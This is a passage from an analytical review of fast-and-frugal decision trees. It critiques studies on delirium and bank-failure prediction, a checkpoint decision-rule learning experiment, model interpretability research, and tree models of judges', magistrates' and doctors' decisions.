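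Several things had changed. The new patients were adults of all ages, averaging 53, and only 9 per cent counted as positive. The outcome was also defined differently, because staff had scored patients in the recovery room, where a single point on the delirium scale counted as positive. The records lacked the illness index and the site of surgery, so the researchers had to reconstruct both from billing and diagnosis codes. The study can't show which of these changes worsened the tree's performance most. The hospital would have learned nothing useful about these patients if it had simply programmed the 2022 tree into its record system for use before surgery.

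Wegwarth and colleagues then built new trees from the routine data. The tree for use before surgery has three cues: age, physical condition, and whether the operation is on the locomotor system, such as bones or joints. It uses 1.5 cues on average and has a sensitivity of 0.32, a specificity of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of 0.58. Among 1,000 patients awaiting surgery, about 90 would have delirium. The tree would select 29 of them along with 137 others. It would miss the other 61, so it would be a poor way to rule out delirium. It could still help a ward that has the staff to watch only one patient in six, since 17 per cent of the selected patients would have delirium, against 9 per cent of all patients.

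In tests on held-back records, the new trees had a balanced accuracy of about 0.60, while regression, random forests and other methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52. We can't conclude much about the methods from this gap. Logistic regression found only 3 per cent of the positive patients and cleared 99.7 per cent of the others, so it probably had the same unsuitable default threshold as in Phillips and colleagues' tests. Wegwarth and colleagues recommend trees as aids that help staff assess risk consistently, but don't claim that trees are generally superior. They acknowledge that they didn't study the effects on staff or patients.

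### Bank failures

Economists and psychologists built another tree in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), a Bank of England paper on whether simple methods can help to regulate banks. Their data covered 116 banks in 25 countries, each with more than 100 billion dollars in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed and 74 had survived. *Simplicity versus complexity in financial regulation*, the 2021 journal version, explains that few of the 42 technically defaulted, because governments rescued them. A bank therefore generally counted as failed if at least three of six conditions held, such as partial nationalisation or large state guarantees.

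Aikman and colleagues compared 11 indicators of a bank's health. For each, they looked for the cut-off with the largest difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which also gives the best balanced accuracy. They then chose four of the five best indicators for the tree.

| Cue | Sign of failure | Balanced accuracy of the cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio (capital as a share of all assets) | below 4.15% | 70% |
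| Wholesale funding (mostly borrowing from other institutions and markets) | above $177 billion | 70% |
| Retail loans divided by retail deposits | above 1.42 | 67% |
| Stock market value as a share of risk-weighted assets | below 16.82% | 65% |

The leverage ratio comes first in the tree. Aikman and colleagues based the order of the cues and the exits on economic reasoning rather than an algorithm. The leverage ratio is simpler than the official capital ratio of the time, which gave less weight to assets that regulators considered safe. The official ratio had a balanced accuracy of only 61 per cent. Its median was 7.9 per cent for the banks that failed and 8.3 per cent for those that survived, so it barely separated them. The median leverage ratios were further apart in relative terms, at 3.5 per cent for the failed banks and 4.7 per cent for the survivors.

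Aikman and colleagues found that fast-and-frugal trees could predict bank failures about as well as regression. Keller and Katsikopoulos add that none of 20 versions of logistic regression using the same indicators beat the bank tree. However, the tree's cues and cut-offs came from the same banks and the same crisis, so it performs well on those banks partly because it was fitted to them. Bank crises are rare and differ from one another, so a fair test is hard to arrange.

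The tree might predict failure less well if supervisors relied on it, because a bank that knows the cut-off can aim to stay just on the right side of it, much as insurgents could put a second person in the car. A possible sign of this is that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well among American banks, which, unlike most of the others, already had to keep the ratio above a legal minimum. Aikman and colleagues call their tree "purely illustrative" and say that judgement must always play a key role. They don't report that any supervisor used it.

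### The case for clinicians

In *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians*, Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026) argue that doctors often have good reasons to resist standard decision models. These models can be opaque and require overwhelming calculations, yet still be too simplistic for medical problems that are poorly defined or lack information. The paper recommends trees instead, with applications to monitoring babies before birth and deciding who needs intensive care, and describes their existing clinical use as wide and successful.

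The hospital studies support part of this case, in that a few well-chosen cues can contain most of the useful information and a doctor can check them quickly. But the delirium trees show that short trees have their own problem with missing information. When a tree decides half of its cases on one cue, a poor substitute for that cue affects all of those cases. And in Michigan, admissions fell without a tree, after a conference and some discussion among colleagues. Hagen thinks this informal feedback explains the improvement. A hospital considering a tree should therefore compare it with teaching doctors which signs matter, as well as with a complicated chart.

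The word "successful" is harder to justify, because old records only show what happened after the decisions people actually made. If a patient did well in the coronary care unit, the records can't show how that patient would have done in an ordinary bed. They also can't show whether a tired doctor would follow the tree or overrule it.

Field studies can answer some of these questions because they record real decisions and their outcomes. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports what happened when a hospital introduced a rule for patients with possible heart trouble. Doctors sent 36 per cent of patients without major complications to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward, up from 21 per cent before the change. They sent 8 of 9 patients with major complications to a monitored unit before the change and 33 of 35 afterwards. Nine patients are too few to show that the rule was as safe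 as the old practice.

Even then, a before-and-after comparison can mislead. If Green and Mehr had compared their trial year only with 1984 and 1985, they would have credited the cards with cutting admissions from 90 to 54 per cent. They avoided this mistake by taking the cards away every other week and finding that admissions were just as low without them.

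## Experiments on whether people can learn, apply and remember a tree

The Michigan doctors remembered the factors on their pocket card but not the probabilities, so the form of a rule may affect how much of it people remember. Keller and colleagues tested this by giving each of 186 people the checkpoint rule in one of three forms: the fast-and-frugal tree, the complete tree or a risk table. The table lists a risk for each of the eight combinations of answers, and its users have to shoot if the risk is above 50 per cent. Western armed forces use tables of this kind. All three forms lead to the same decision for every vehicle, so the experiment compares their ease of use rather than their accuracy.

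### The checkpoint task

Each form had 62 participants, who studied it for three minutes. They then watched video clips from a military training simulation, in the role of a soldier guarding a checkpoint. A vehicle took about 27.5 seconds to arrive if it slowed down and 16.7 seconds if it didn't. In that time, participants had to decide whether to let it pass or use lethal force. The cues appeared gradually, as they would on a real road, and participants could usually count the occupants only when the vehicle was close.

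After each decision, the screen showed the outcome for three seconds and then explained whether the participant had applied the rule correctly. The explanation stayed on the screen for 15 seconds unless the participant clicked to continue. Keller and colleagues used the time participants spent on the explanation as one measure of how quickly they learned.

To finish, a participant had to classify each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which meant judging at least 40 vehicles. An error on a combination reset its count to zero, and a combination stopped appearing once its count reached five.

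The participants then answered questions about themselves and took the Berlin Numeracy Test, a short test of how well people understand probabilities. Twelve to 15 minutes after the last vehicle, the program unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their tree or table from memory. The score was the share of the eight combinations for which the reproduced tree or table gave the right verdict.

### Results

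The users of the fast-and-frugal tree did best on every measure.

| Measure | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median vehicles needed to finish | 47.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median time spent on explanations | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Mean error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Mean recall score | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| People with perfect recall | 58 of 62 | 49 of 62 | 30 of 62 |

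Keller and colleagues describe all the effects as large in their abstract, but their tables contradict this. They express the difference between two groups as *r*, for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. None of the eight comparisons with the fast-and-frugal tree reaches 0.5.

| Measure | *r*, against complete tree | *r*, against risk table |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles needed to finish | 0.28 | 0.21 |
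| Time spent on explanations | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Error rate | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Recall score | 0.21 | 0.48 |

The evidence is weakest for the number of vehicles. A test on all the data favours the fast-and-frugal tree over both alternatives, but the slower learners in the other groups partly caught up. The tree's advantage over the risk table was not quite statistically significant over vehicles 40 to 60. It was significant when the analysis stopped at vehicle 55, but Keller and colleagues seem to have chosen these windows after seeing where the groups differed.

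The paper also gives two sets of error rates. Its text gives 9, 14 and 15 per cent, which would make the fast-and-frugal tree's advantage about twice as large as in the table above. The table's figures are more plausible because they fit the paper's regression, in which the odds of an error are 26 per cent higher with the complete tree and 33 per cent higher with the risk table than with the fast-and-frugal tree. Starting from 10.1 per cent, these increases give error rates of about 12.4 and 13.0 per cent.

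Keller and colleagues left out of the viewing times participants who apparently never noticed that they could skip the explanations. They report excluding 36 people, but the remaining groups add up to 153 of the 186 participants, which implies 33. The figures for vehicles needed cover the same 153 people, although the paper gives a reason for the exclusion only for viewing times. The error rates cover 174 people, and the recall scores cover all 186.

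The number of vehicles and the error rate also partly measure the same thing. Every error resets a count, which adds vehicles, so a group with fewer errors will nearly always finish sooner. People also made these errors while they were still learning, so the error rate doesn't show how often they would misapply a rule they had already mastered.

The fast-and-frugal tree saves a modest amount of training time. Keller and colleagues estimate that switching to it could save several hundred hours if 5,000 soldiers had to learn the rule. However, explanations took an average of 160 seconds with the fast-and-frugal tree, 225 with the complete tree and 260 with the risk table, so the saving would be only 90 to 140 hours, or one to two minutes per soldier.

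The recall results are more impressive, at least against the risk table. Only about half of the people who used the table could reproduce it perfectly, although all of them had recently classified every combination correctly five times in a row. That success also makes the low scores harder to interpret, because someone may know exactly which vehicles to stop and still be unable to redraw a table with eight rows. The paper's median of 91.5 per cent for the risk table is also slightly puzzling, because with eight combinations and only 30 perfect scores out of 62, the median can't be above 87.5 per cent.

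Recall depended on numeracy among people who used the complete tree or the risk table, but people who used the fast-and-frugal tree did well whatever their numeracy score. This could matter for training recruits who are uncomfortable with numbers. But the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.045), and 58 of the 62 people in the fast-and-frugal group had the maximum recall score, so numeracy could hardly affect recall in that group. Numeracy didn't change the fast-and-frugal tree's advantage in learning speed or errors.

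### Why the fast-and-frugal tree was easier

Keller and colleagues had predicted the result by counting parameters, the separate choices that define a model. They counted four for the fast-and-frugal tree: which cue comes first, which decision its exit leads to, and the same two choices for the second cue. The remaining cue comes last and has both exits, so it adds no parameters. They counted eight each for the complete tree and the risk table, one decision for each combination of answers.

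One can check this count against the number of different models a learner would have to tell apart. With three cues, there are 24 possible fast-and-frugal trees if the learner already knows which answers point to danger. A complete tree assigns a verdict to each of eight combinations of answers, which can be done in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If its learner also knows which answers point to danger, and a further warning sign never makes a vehicle safer, only 20 of those assignments are possible, fewer than the number of fast-and-frugal trees. The complete tree is therefore much harder to learn only for someone who memorises the eight verdicts one by one.

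Some participants reduced their model to an equivalent one-sentence rule, which was to shoot if the driver was alone and there was at least one other sign of danger. In a debriefing, eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the risk table reported doing this, compared with one user of the fast-and-frugal tree. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the fast-and-frugal tree gave people a compact rule that the others had to work out for themselves. A fourth group that learned the one-sentence rule would have shown whether the tree has any advantage over plain words.

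The complete tree was also a weak comparison because it includes questions that can't change the answer. If a vehicle has several occupants, users must still answer two more questions, although all four possible endings are "not hostile". If a lone driver ignores the signal, they must answer questions about further signs although the verdict is already certain. Removing these questions turns the complete tree into the fast-and-frugal tree. The experiment thus shows that cutting useless questions makes a tree easier to learn and remember. This is useful to know because armed forces do use tables that list every combination. But the experiment doesn't show that a fast-and-frugal tree is easier than a branching tree in which every question matters.

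The experiment used only three cues, so it can't show how quickly the advantage grows or disappears in longer trees. The mix of vehicles was also unusual. When all cue combinations are equally frequent, half of the vehicles have several occupants and the fast-and-frugal tree needs 1.75 cues on average, compared with only 1.2 in the Afghan reports. The tree might therefore save soldiers more effort than it saved the participants. None of the four measures was decision time, so the experiment provides no direct evidence that stopping early makes decisions faster. People often had to wait for the first cue anyway, because they could see the occupants only at close range.

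Of the 186 participants, whose average age was 26, 178 had never served in the military, six had done only nine months of compulsory service and two had been professional soldiers. Few therefore had prior habits that could affect the comparison, but soldiers in Afghanistan usually escalated when a vehicle ignored their signals. They would have to unlearn this to follow the tree, and even if students remember the diagram after 15 minutes, soldiers may return to their habit after three months.

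### Looking a rule up and knowing it by heart

In an earlier experiment, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of written rules. Business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables than with the other formats, and voted the tables the easiest to use.

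The two results can both be right because the tasks differ. According to cognitive fit theory, which Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, people do best when the format suits the task. Tables suit finding single values, while trees suit seeing how things are related. A table can be excellent for looking up an answer and still be hard to memorise, since most of its rows look alike. It may therefore suit a hospital that can put a chart on the wall better than a soldier who has to know the rule by heart.

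The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton makes a similar distinction about size in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He considers a strict sense of transparency, in which a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. For decision trees, this could depend on the size of the whole tree or on the number of steps for one case. A complete tree with ten yes-or-no cues has 1,024 exits but takes only ten questions to use, so a person could easily follow it on paper but could not realistically remember it. A fast-and-frugal tree with ten cues has 11 exits and asks at most ten questions, so it is fairly small in both senses. Lipton adds that no type of model is transparent at every size, and that a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

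Response times support counting steps as a measure of how hard a tree is to use. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people took longer to work out a model's prediction by hand the more operations it required, and some needed over 30 minutes for a neural network. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 people up to 98 questions about trees with between 3 and 11 end points. How far people had to read into the tree slowed them down most. Reading further made classification significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons and made it seem harder in 16, though it didn't lead to more wrong answers.

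This favours fast-and-frugal trees whose first questions settle most cases. Fast-and-frugal trees are also as deep as possible for their number of exits, but that may not be a disadvantage. When Piltaver and colleagues showed participants two trees with nine exits each, one two levels deep and the other four, participants on average had almost no preference between them.

Experience also mattered when people used a tree to find unusual cases. Data-mining experts gave the right answer 89 per cent of the time, and students 64 per cent. A tree's users may therefore not find it transparent even if its designers do.

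A newer study qualifies the finding that trees are easy to remember. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Some learned from a branching tree with two or three levels, and others from a list of weights to multiply and add. They could see the tree or the weights in some trials but not in others. The table shows how often people who had learned from a tree predicted the network's answer correctly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

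| Data | Tree visible | Tree hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Wine | 74.8% | 63.9% |

Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For the wines, people who had learned from weights scored 72.3 per cent from memory, better than those who had learned from a tree. For the mushrooms, where the cues had less regular effects, people did much better with a visible tree than with visible weights, with which they scored only 65.6 per cent.

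These scores are lower than the 98 per cent in the checkpoint experiment, but the two are not quite comparable because the trees matched the network in only 90 per cent of the cases shown, so even perfect use of a tree would have scored 90. A more important difference is probably that Bin Rawshan and colleagues used trees with numeric cut-offs and didn't train people until they had mastered them. Users of the complete checkpoint tree also recalled 91 per cent, so thorough practice and three meaningful yes-or-no cues seem to explain much of the good recall. The bank tree, with cut-offs such as 4.15 per cent and 177 billion dollars, would presumably be harder to remember than the checkpoint tree, although both are fast-and-frugal.

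Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees with two levels and trees with three. They excluded 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried to take part, for failing simple comprehension questions at the start. Their results therefore describe people who had already understood the instructions, and a tool meant for a whole workforce would also have to work for the others.

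### What counts as understanding

Keller and colleagues were right to measure people's performance. Asking people whether they find a model clear would be easier, but their opinions can be misleading. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five methods of explaining a model's output and found that users' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them anticipate what the model would do.

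People who can state a rule can't always apply it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people saw explanations of an AI system's decisions, some of them deliberately wrong, then described the system's rule and predicted its decisions. Among those who saw only correct explanations, 14 described the rule correctly, and 12 of them also predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions. When 85 per cent of the explanations were correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 predicted that well. Some of the 17 may have picked up a key word without understanding how to use it. Keller and colleagues tested both recall and application, so a participant couldn't do well on every measure just by remembering the diagram.

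The researchers didn't test whether people could teach the tree to others, although their definition of transparency includes teaching. They also didn't test whether people understood why each question was in the tree. A participant could learn to let cars with several occupants pass without knowing that the rule depends on attackers travelling alone.

### Noticing when a rule is wrong

That kind of understanding matters when the tree is wrong. The tree would let two attackers in one car through. In training, participants had to let cars with several occupants pass five times in a row, even when the drivers ignored the signal and the cars matched an intelligence warning, and shooting counted as an error. The training thus rewarded people for ignoring the signs that might make a good soldier overrule the tree.

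Seeing how a model works might help people notice when it goes wrong. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, but only because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor would probably object at once to a short tree that treated asthma as a sign of low risk, but might never notice the same rule in a model with thousands of them.

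The best test of this hope was discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all the conditions the researchers compared.

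As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though, on ordinary apartments, people would have done better to copy their model's predictions than to adjust them.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When they added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups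 essentially disappeared.

People were also better at correcting the model when they had estimated the price themselves before seeing the model's estimate. This suggests that soldiers or doctors could be trained to judge a case before applying the tree and to re-examine it if the two results differ, though soldiers at a checkpoint may not have time to do this.

These results concern weighted sums, and a three-question tree contains much less detail to distract its user. A tree may be worse in one respect, though, because its user can stop looking early, while someone reading a weighted sum has to take in every value it uses. A person following the checkpoint tree, for example, can count two occupants and turn to the next car without noticing the weapon.

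Wider evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on people who classify cases with the help of AI. Adding explanations to the AI's advice improved their performance only slightly, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Most of these explanations listed influential features or showed similar cases, so the finding may not carry over to people who apply a whole tree themselves.

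An experiment could test this directly by teaching people the checkpoint tree and then having them judge vehicles, including a few that the tree plainly gets wrong. Some participants would learn only the questions, and others would also learn the reason for each one. The researchers would have to count how often people overrule the tree when it is right as well as when it is wrong, because overruling it too readily would bring back the false alarms it was meant to prevent.

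## Trees as descriptions of judges, doctors and other decision makers

A fast-and-frugal tree may predict London magistrates' bail decisions, even though nobody taught the magistrates to use one. Psychologists have studied trees as descriptions of how magistrates, doctors and others decide. They judge a tree by how closely it matches people's decisions, whether or not those decisions are good.

### Fitting a rule to a person's decisions

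Most of these studies follow the same steps.

1. Collect many decisions that people made in one role, along with the information they had about each case.
2. Use a random half of the cases to build a tree that reproduces the decisions.
3. Use the same half to build a weighted sum.
4. Count how often each model gives the person's actual decision in the other half, and repeat everything with new random halves.

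Researchers can take the cases from real files or invent them. Real files record decisions people made on the job, but may omit something the person saw or heard. With invented cases, researchers control all the information. For example, 35 general practitioners around Plymouth decided on a computer whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 imaginary patients, based on 13 cues. Occasionally researchers can measure accuracy as well as fidelity. Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011), in *Simply criminal*, showed each of 40 burglars 20 photographs of homes and asked whether anyone was in. The researchers knew the answer, so they could compare the burglars' decisions with the truth as well as with the models.

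Many of these studies use a tree called the matching heuristic, in which every exit before the last cue leads to the same decision, such as refusing bail. For each cue, the researcher first chooses a critical value, the answer that counts as a reason to refuse. The researcher then ranks the cues by how often the person refused bail when the critical value was present. Max ranks cues similarly, but uses real outcomes instead of the person's decisions. Finally, the researcher chooses the number of cues that best reproduces the decisions in the first half of the data.

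A matching heuristic with three cues means "refuse if at least one of the three reasons is present", so researchers can't infer the order of the questions from the decisions.

It is usually compared with Franklin's rule, a weighted sum named after Benjamin Franklin, who advised a friend to list the pros and cons of a choice and weigh them against each other.

### Bail in two London courts

When an English court adjourns a criminal case, the magistrates decide what happens to the defendant until the next hearing. They can grant bail without conditions, grant bail with conditions, or order custody, as Dhami (2001) describes in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*. The Bail Act 1976 gives most defendants a right to bail unless there are substantial grounds for believing that they would abscond, commit another offence or interfere with witnesses. Magistrates are supposed to consider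 how serious the offence is, how strong the evidence is, and the defendant's record and ties to the community.

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, studied several hundred hearings in two London courts. She compared the matching heuristic with a weighted sum that represented due process, in which the court takes all relevant information into account. The heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts.

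The tree for one court has three questions. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions? Had a previous bench imposed conditions or custody? Had the police done so? A yes to any question leads to a punitive decision, meaning conditions or custody, and three noes lead to unconditional bail. The tree contains none of the considerations in the official account of the role. Under it, a defendant accused of theft and one accused of a serious assault would get the same decision if the police, the previous bench and the prosecution had treated them alike.

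If the magistrates followed this rule exactly, they would also keep repeating a punitive decision. Suppose the police impose conditions on a defendant and the first bench keeps them for that reason. Every later bench would then keep them because the previous bench did, even if the prosecution no longer asked for anything. No question in the tree could end the conditions while the case continued.

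Dhami concluded that the magistrates were "passing the buck". They have a reason to do this, because the public may blame them if they release someone who then commits a violent crime, whereas nobody can find out whether a defendant held in custody would have behaved well. A magistrate who has followed the police or the prosecution can at least share the blame. The tree is consistent with this explanation, but also with others, because the data only record what the magistrates decided, not why.

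The magistrates may have treated the earlier decisions by police and prosecutors as summaries of the evidence. This can be sensible, because police and prosecutors have usually spent longer on a case than the court has and know more about it. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. One would expect some relation if the police and prosecutors had been weighing the evidence. However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was none, and the police may have acted on information that an observer in court never heard.

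The procedure may explain part of the pattern. When the prosecution doesn't object to bail, the court has no dispute to settle and the law favours release. A magistrate who then grants bail is following the prosecution's lead, but is also roughly following the Act.

It is also unclear why fear of blame should make people use less information. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008), in *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, cite experiments in which people who had to justify their decisions processed information more thoroughly, and suggest that doctors may avoid simple heuristics for this reason. The two ideas are compatible if people's use of information depends on which justification others will accept. "The prosecution asked for it" may be enough in court, while a doctor may have to explain ignoring a symptom.

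An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would randomly vary the prosecution's request in otherwise identical written cases and ask magistrates to decide them. If the request changed the decisions, magistrates and prosecutors couldn't merely have been reacting to the same facts. Such an experiment is feasible, since Dhami and Peter Ayton asked magistrates to decide realistic written cases in 2001. It wouldn't show whether magistrates followed the request out of self-protection or trust.

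The tree also puts conditional bail and custody in the same "punitive" class, although a defendant who has to report to a police station once a week is much better off than one in prison. A model could predict every punitive decision correctly without distinguishing the defendants who go to prison from those who get conditional bail.

### Traffic judges and a fairer contest

Arndt Bröder criticised how the earlier study with Ayton compared the two models, because the number of cues could be adjusted for the matching heuristic, while the weighted sum had to use them all. This gave the heuristic an extra free parameter, which it also had in the 2003 study. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) tried to repeat the finding with a fairer comparison. They coded 639 closed cases of two traffic judges in a large Israeli town, 351 from Judge A and 288 from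 Judge B.

Leiser and Schatzberg first changed how the critical value is chosen. Dhami had used the answer that was most common among punitive decisions, but that answer can have the lower rate of punishment. In their example, a court severely punishes 300 of 400 men (75 per cent) and 90 of 100 women (90 per cent). Dhami's method makes "male" the reason to punish because most of the people punished severely are men, even though the rate is higher for women. Leiser and Schatzberg instead choose the answer with the higher rate.

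In the traffic cases, using rates raised the share of held-back decisions that the heuristic predicted correctly from 57 to 61 per cent. With that change, the weighted sum was slightly more accurate than the heuristic, but not significantly. It was significantly more accurate when the heuristic used Dhami's critical values and the sum had suitable weights. Leiser and Schatzberg therefore didn't reproduce the finding that the heuristic predicted better. Fitting the number of cues in the weighted sum, Bröder's extra parameter, didn't make the sum more accurate.

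The original comparison also weighted the cues oddly. Each cue's weight was the rate of punitive decisions when the cue had its critical value. If a court is punitive in 75 per cent of cases with a cue and 70 per cent of cases without it, the cue is almost useless, but its weight is 0.75. Another cue might raise the rate from 30 to 50 per cent and get a weight of only 0.50. For Judge A, gender and type of vehicle had almost no connection with punishment, yet their weights of 0.51 and 0.50 add up to more than the 0.89 of the most informative cue. Leiser and Schatzberg also tried weights based on the difference between the two rates, which would be 5 and 20 percentage points in the examples above. This didn't significantly improve accuracy, but the sum then needed about six cues instead of nine.

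The threshold could also have caused errors. It was the average score, which about half of cases usually exceed. This suited the traffic data, because the researchers had split the punishments at the median, but it would be much less suitable for a court that was punitive in only a quarter of its cases. If a weighted sum built this way performs worse than a tree, that is therefore only weak evidence against weighing in general.

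The matching heuristic was more frugal. In the final comparison it used at most 1.7 cues on average, although an earlier round with apparently the same settings gave 3.3. Leiser and Schatzberg find it remarkable that the heuristic did nearly as well with so little information. But both models got about four decisions in ten wrong, and guessing would have got five wrong. One reason may be the measure of punishment, which gave equal weight to fines, licence suspensions and prison terms. The judges sometimes substituted one for another, for example by sparing the licence of someone who drove for a living, and nobody knows how much of one penalty they considered equal to another.

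The two judges had the same role, but different cues predicted their decisions. The researchers compared 11 cues and found practically no correlation between how informative each cue was for one judge and for the other. Local lawyers had already told them that the two judges decided differently. A single tree for "traffic judges" would not have shown this difference. Dhami's trees describe whole courts, so they may also miss differences between magistrates.

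Judge A's decisions also depended on combinations of cues. The judge punished 46 per cent of Arab defendants severely if they came to court and 89 per cent if they didn't. For Jewish defendants the figures were 45 and 49 per cent. Descriptive models are useful because they can reveal patterns like this, which no official account of a judge's role would include. But the 89 per cent is based on only about 28 cases, and the researchers picked this set of cues after trying several. This is too little evidence to establish discrimination, though it is a reason to examine more of the judge's files.

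### Doctors' prescribing

In *Fast and frugal versus regression models of human judgement*, Dhami and Harries (2001) compared the matching heuristic with regression as descriptions of doctors' prescribing and found that the two fitted about equally well. In *Regression versus fast and frugal models of decision-making*, Smith and Gilhooly (2006) studied prescriptions for depression and found that the heuristic did better than regression.

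Both kinds of model can show that a doctor relies on little information. In regressions on general practitioners' decisions about prescribing and heart disease, only four of the 12 or 13 available cues influenced a doctor, on average. A doctor who uses few cues isn't necessarily using a tree, since the doctor could also be weighing those cues against each other.

Backlund, Bring and colleagues (2009) compared the heuristic with logistic regression in *Improving fast and frugal modeling in relation to regression analysis*. They reanalysed two sets of medical judgements, one about drugs for high blood fats and the other about diagnosing heart failure. Regression fitted the judgements slightly better. The heuristic used significantly fewer cues for heart failure. For the drugs, which method used fewer cues depended on how strictly the researchers selected cues for the regression.

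More seriously, the original heuristic often used the most important cues for the drug decisions in the opposite direction to treatment guidelines. This was probably because it counted patients instead of comparing rates, not because the doctors ignored the guidelines. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have diabetes, and a doctor treats 15 of them and 30 of the 80 without it. Diabetes doubles a patient's chance of treatment, from 38 to 75 per cent. But most of the treated patients don't have diabetes, so a method that counts patients takes the absence of diabetes as a reason to treat. When Backlund and colleagues extended the heuristic to account for how common each answer was, it fitted the drug decisions significantly better and no longer had this problem.

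The mistake shows why a percentage of correct predictions isn't enough, because a tree can match a doctor's decisions fairly often and still reverse one of the doctor's reasons. Anyone who used the original tree to judge whether the doctors followed guidelines would have accused them unfairly.

### Forgiveness and false news

*A signal-detection approach to modeling forgiveness decisions* (Tan, Luan and Katsikopoulos, 2017) treats forgiving as a decision with two possible errors. One can forgive a person who will do more harm, or lose a relationship worth keeping. Participants first decided whether to forgive people in hypothetical scenarios. The researchers fitted two models to those decisions and used the models to predict what the same participants had done in real incidents they recalled. Tan's 2016 dissertation, *Process Modeling in Social Decision Making*, identifies the models as a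 fast-and-frugal tree and Franklin's rule.

Both models matched about 80 per cent of the hypothetical decisions and predicted about 70 per cent of the real ones. Predicting someone's past behaviour at all from a model of their answers to invented stories is impressive. The real incidents are a demanding test because they differ from the scenarios, but memory may make them easier to predict. People who have forgiven a friend may remember the harm as smaller than it seemed at the time, so the cues would partly reflect the decision they are supposed to predict.

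The models also estimated how far each participant leaned towards forgiving or not forgiving. Participants generally leaned in the direction that avoids the more serious error, as signal-detection theory recommends. But because the tree and the weighted sum did equally well, we can't tell from the study whether people stop at one decisive reason or add several together.

Trees did much worse at describing who believes false news. In *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, Borukhson, Lorenz-Spreen and Ragni (2022) used data from three earlier experiments in which 3,794 people each saw 24 to 36 real and fake headlines and judged their accuracy. They built one tree with Max and one with Zig-Zag for each data set, and tested more than ten other models. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of individual judgements each model predicted correctly.

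| Model | Two experiments from 2017 | Experiment from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum based on work by Jay Van Bavel | 83 | 86 |
| Familiarity of the headline, with a cut-off for each person | 75 | 74 |
| Zig-Zag tree | 62 | 69 |
| Max tree | 46 | 60 |
| "Accept" if the headline is true, otherwise "reject" | 71 | 79 |

In the 2017 data, a model that always predicted "reject" was right 60 per cent of the time. The Zig-Zag tree was barely more accurate than that and the Max tree was far less accurate, so Borukhson and colleagues' claim that the trees performed comparatively well is hard to accept.

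The comparison also favoured the weighted sum. The trees had to fit everyone in a data set, whereas the weighted sum had eight numbers that the researchers adjusted separately for each person. They scored it on the same judgements they had used to adjust it. With only 24 to 36 judgements per person, eight adjustable numbers can fit a good deal of chance variation. The researchers defend this scoring on the grounds that each person made too few judgements to split into separate sets for fitting and testing, and they avoided building personal trees because those might overfit.

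The familiarity rule's results suggest that the trees were limited mainly by being fitted to everyone at once. The rule uses one question, whether the headline's familiarity is above a certain level, and each answer leads to a decision. This makes it a fast-and-frugal tree with a single cue. It was fitted to each person separately, and it beat the long trees that the researchers had fitted to everyone. Some of its lead must come from the same reuse of data, but it has only one number to adjust.

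The best model's formula also depends on whether the headline is true, which the participants didn't know. Borukhson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model therefore can't strictly describe how a person thinks.

### Does the tree describe the steps?

Wang and colleagues regard simple heuristics as process models, whose steps are testable hypotheses about how people think. These hypotheses may or may not be true, and Phillips and colleagues do not claim that the trees FFTrees builds describe how people actually think.

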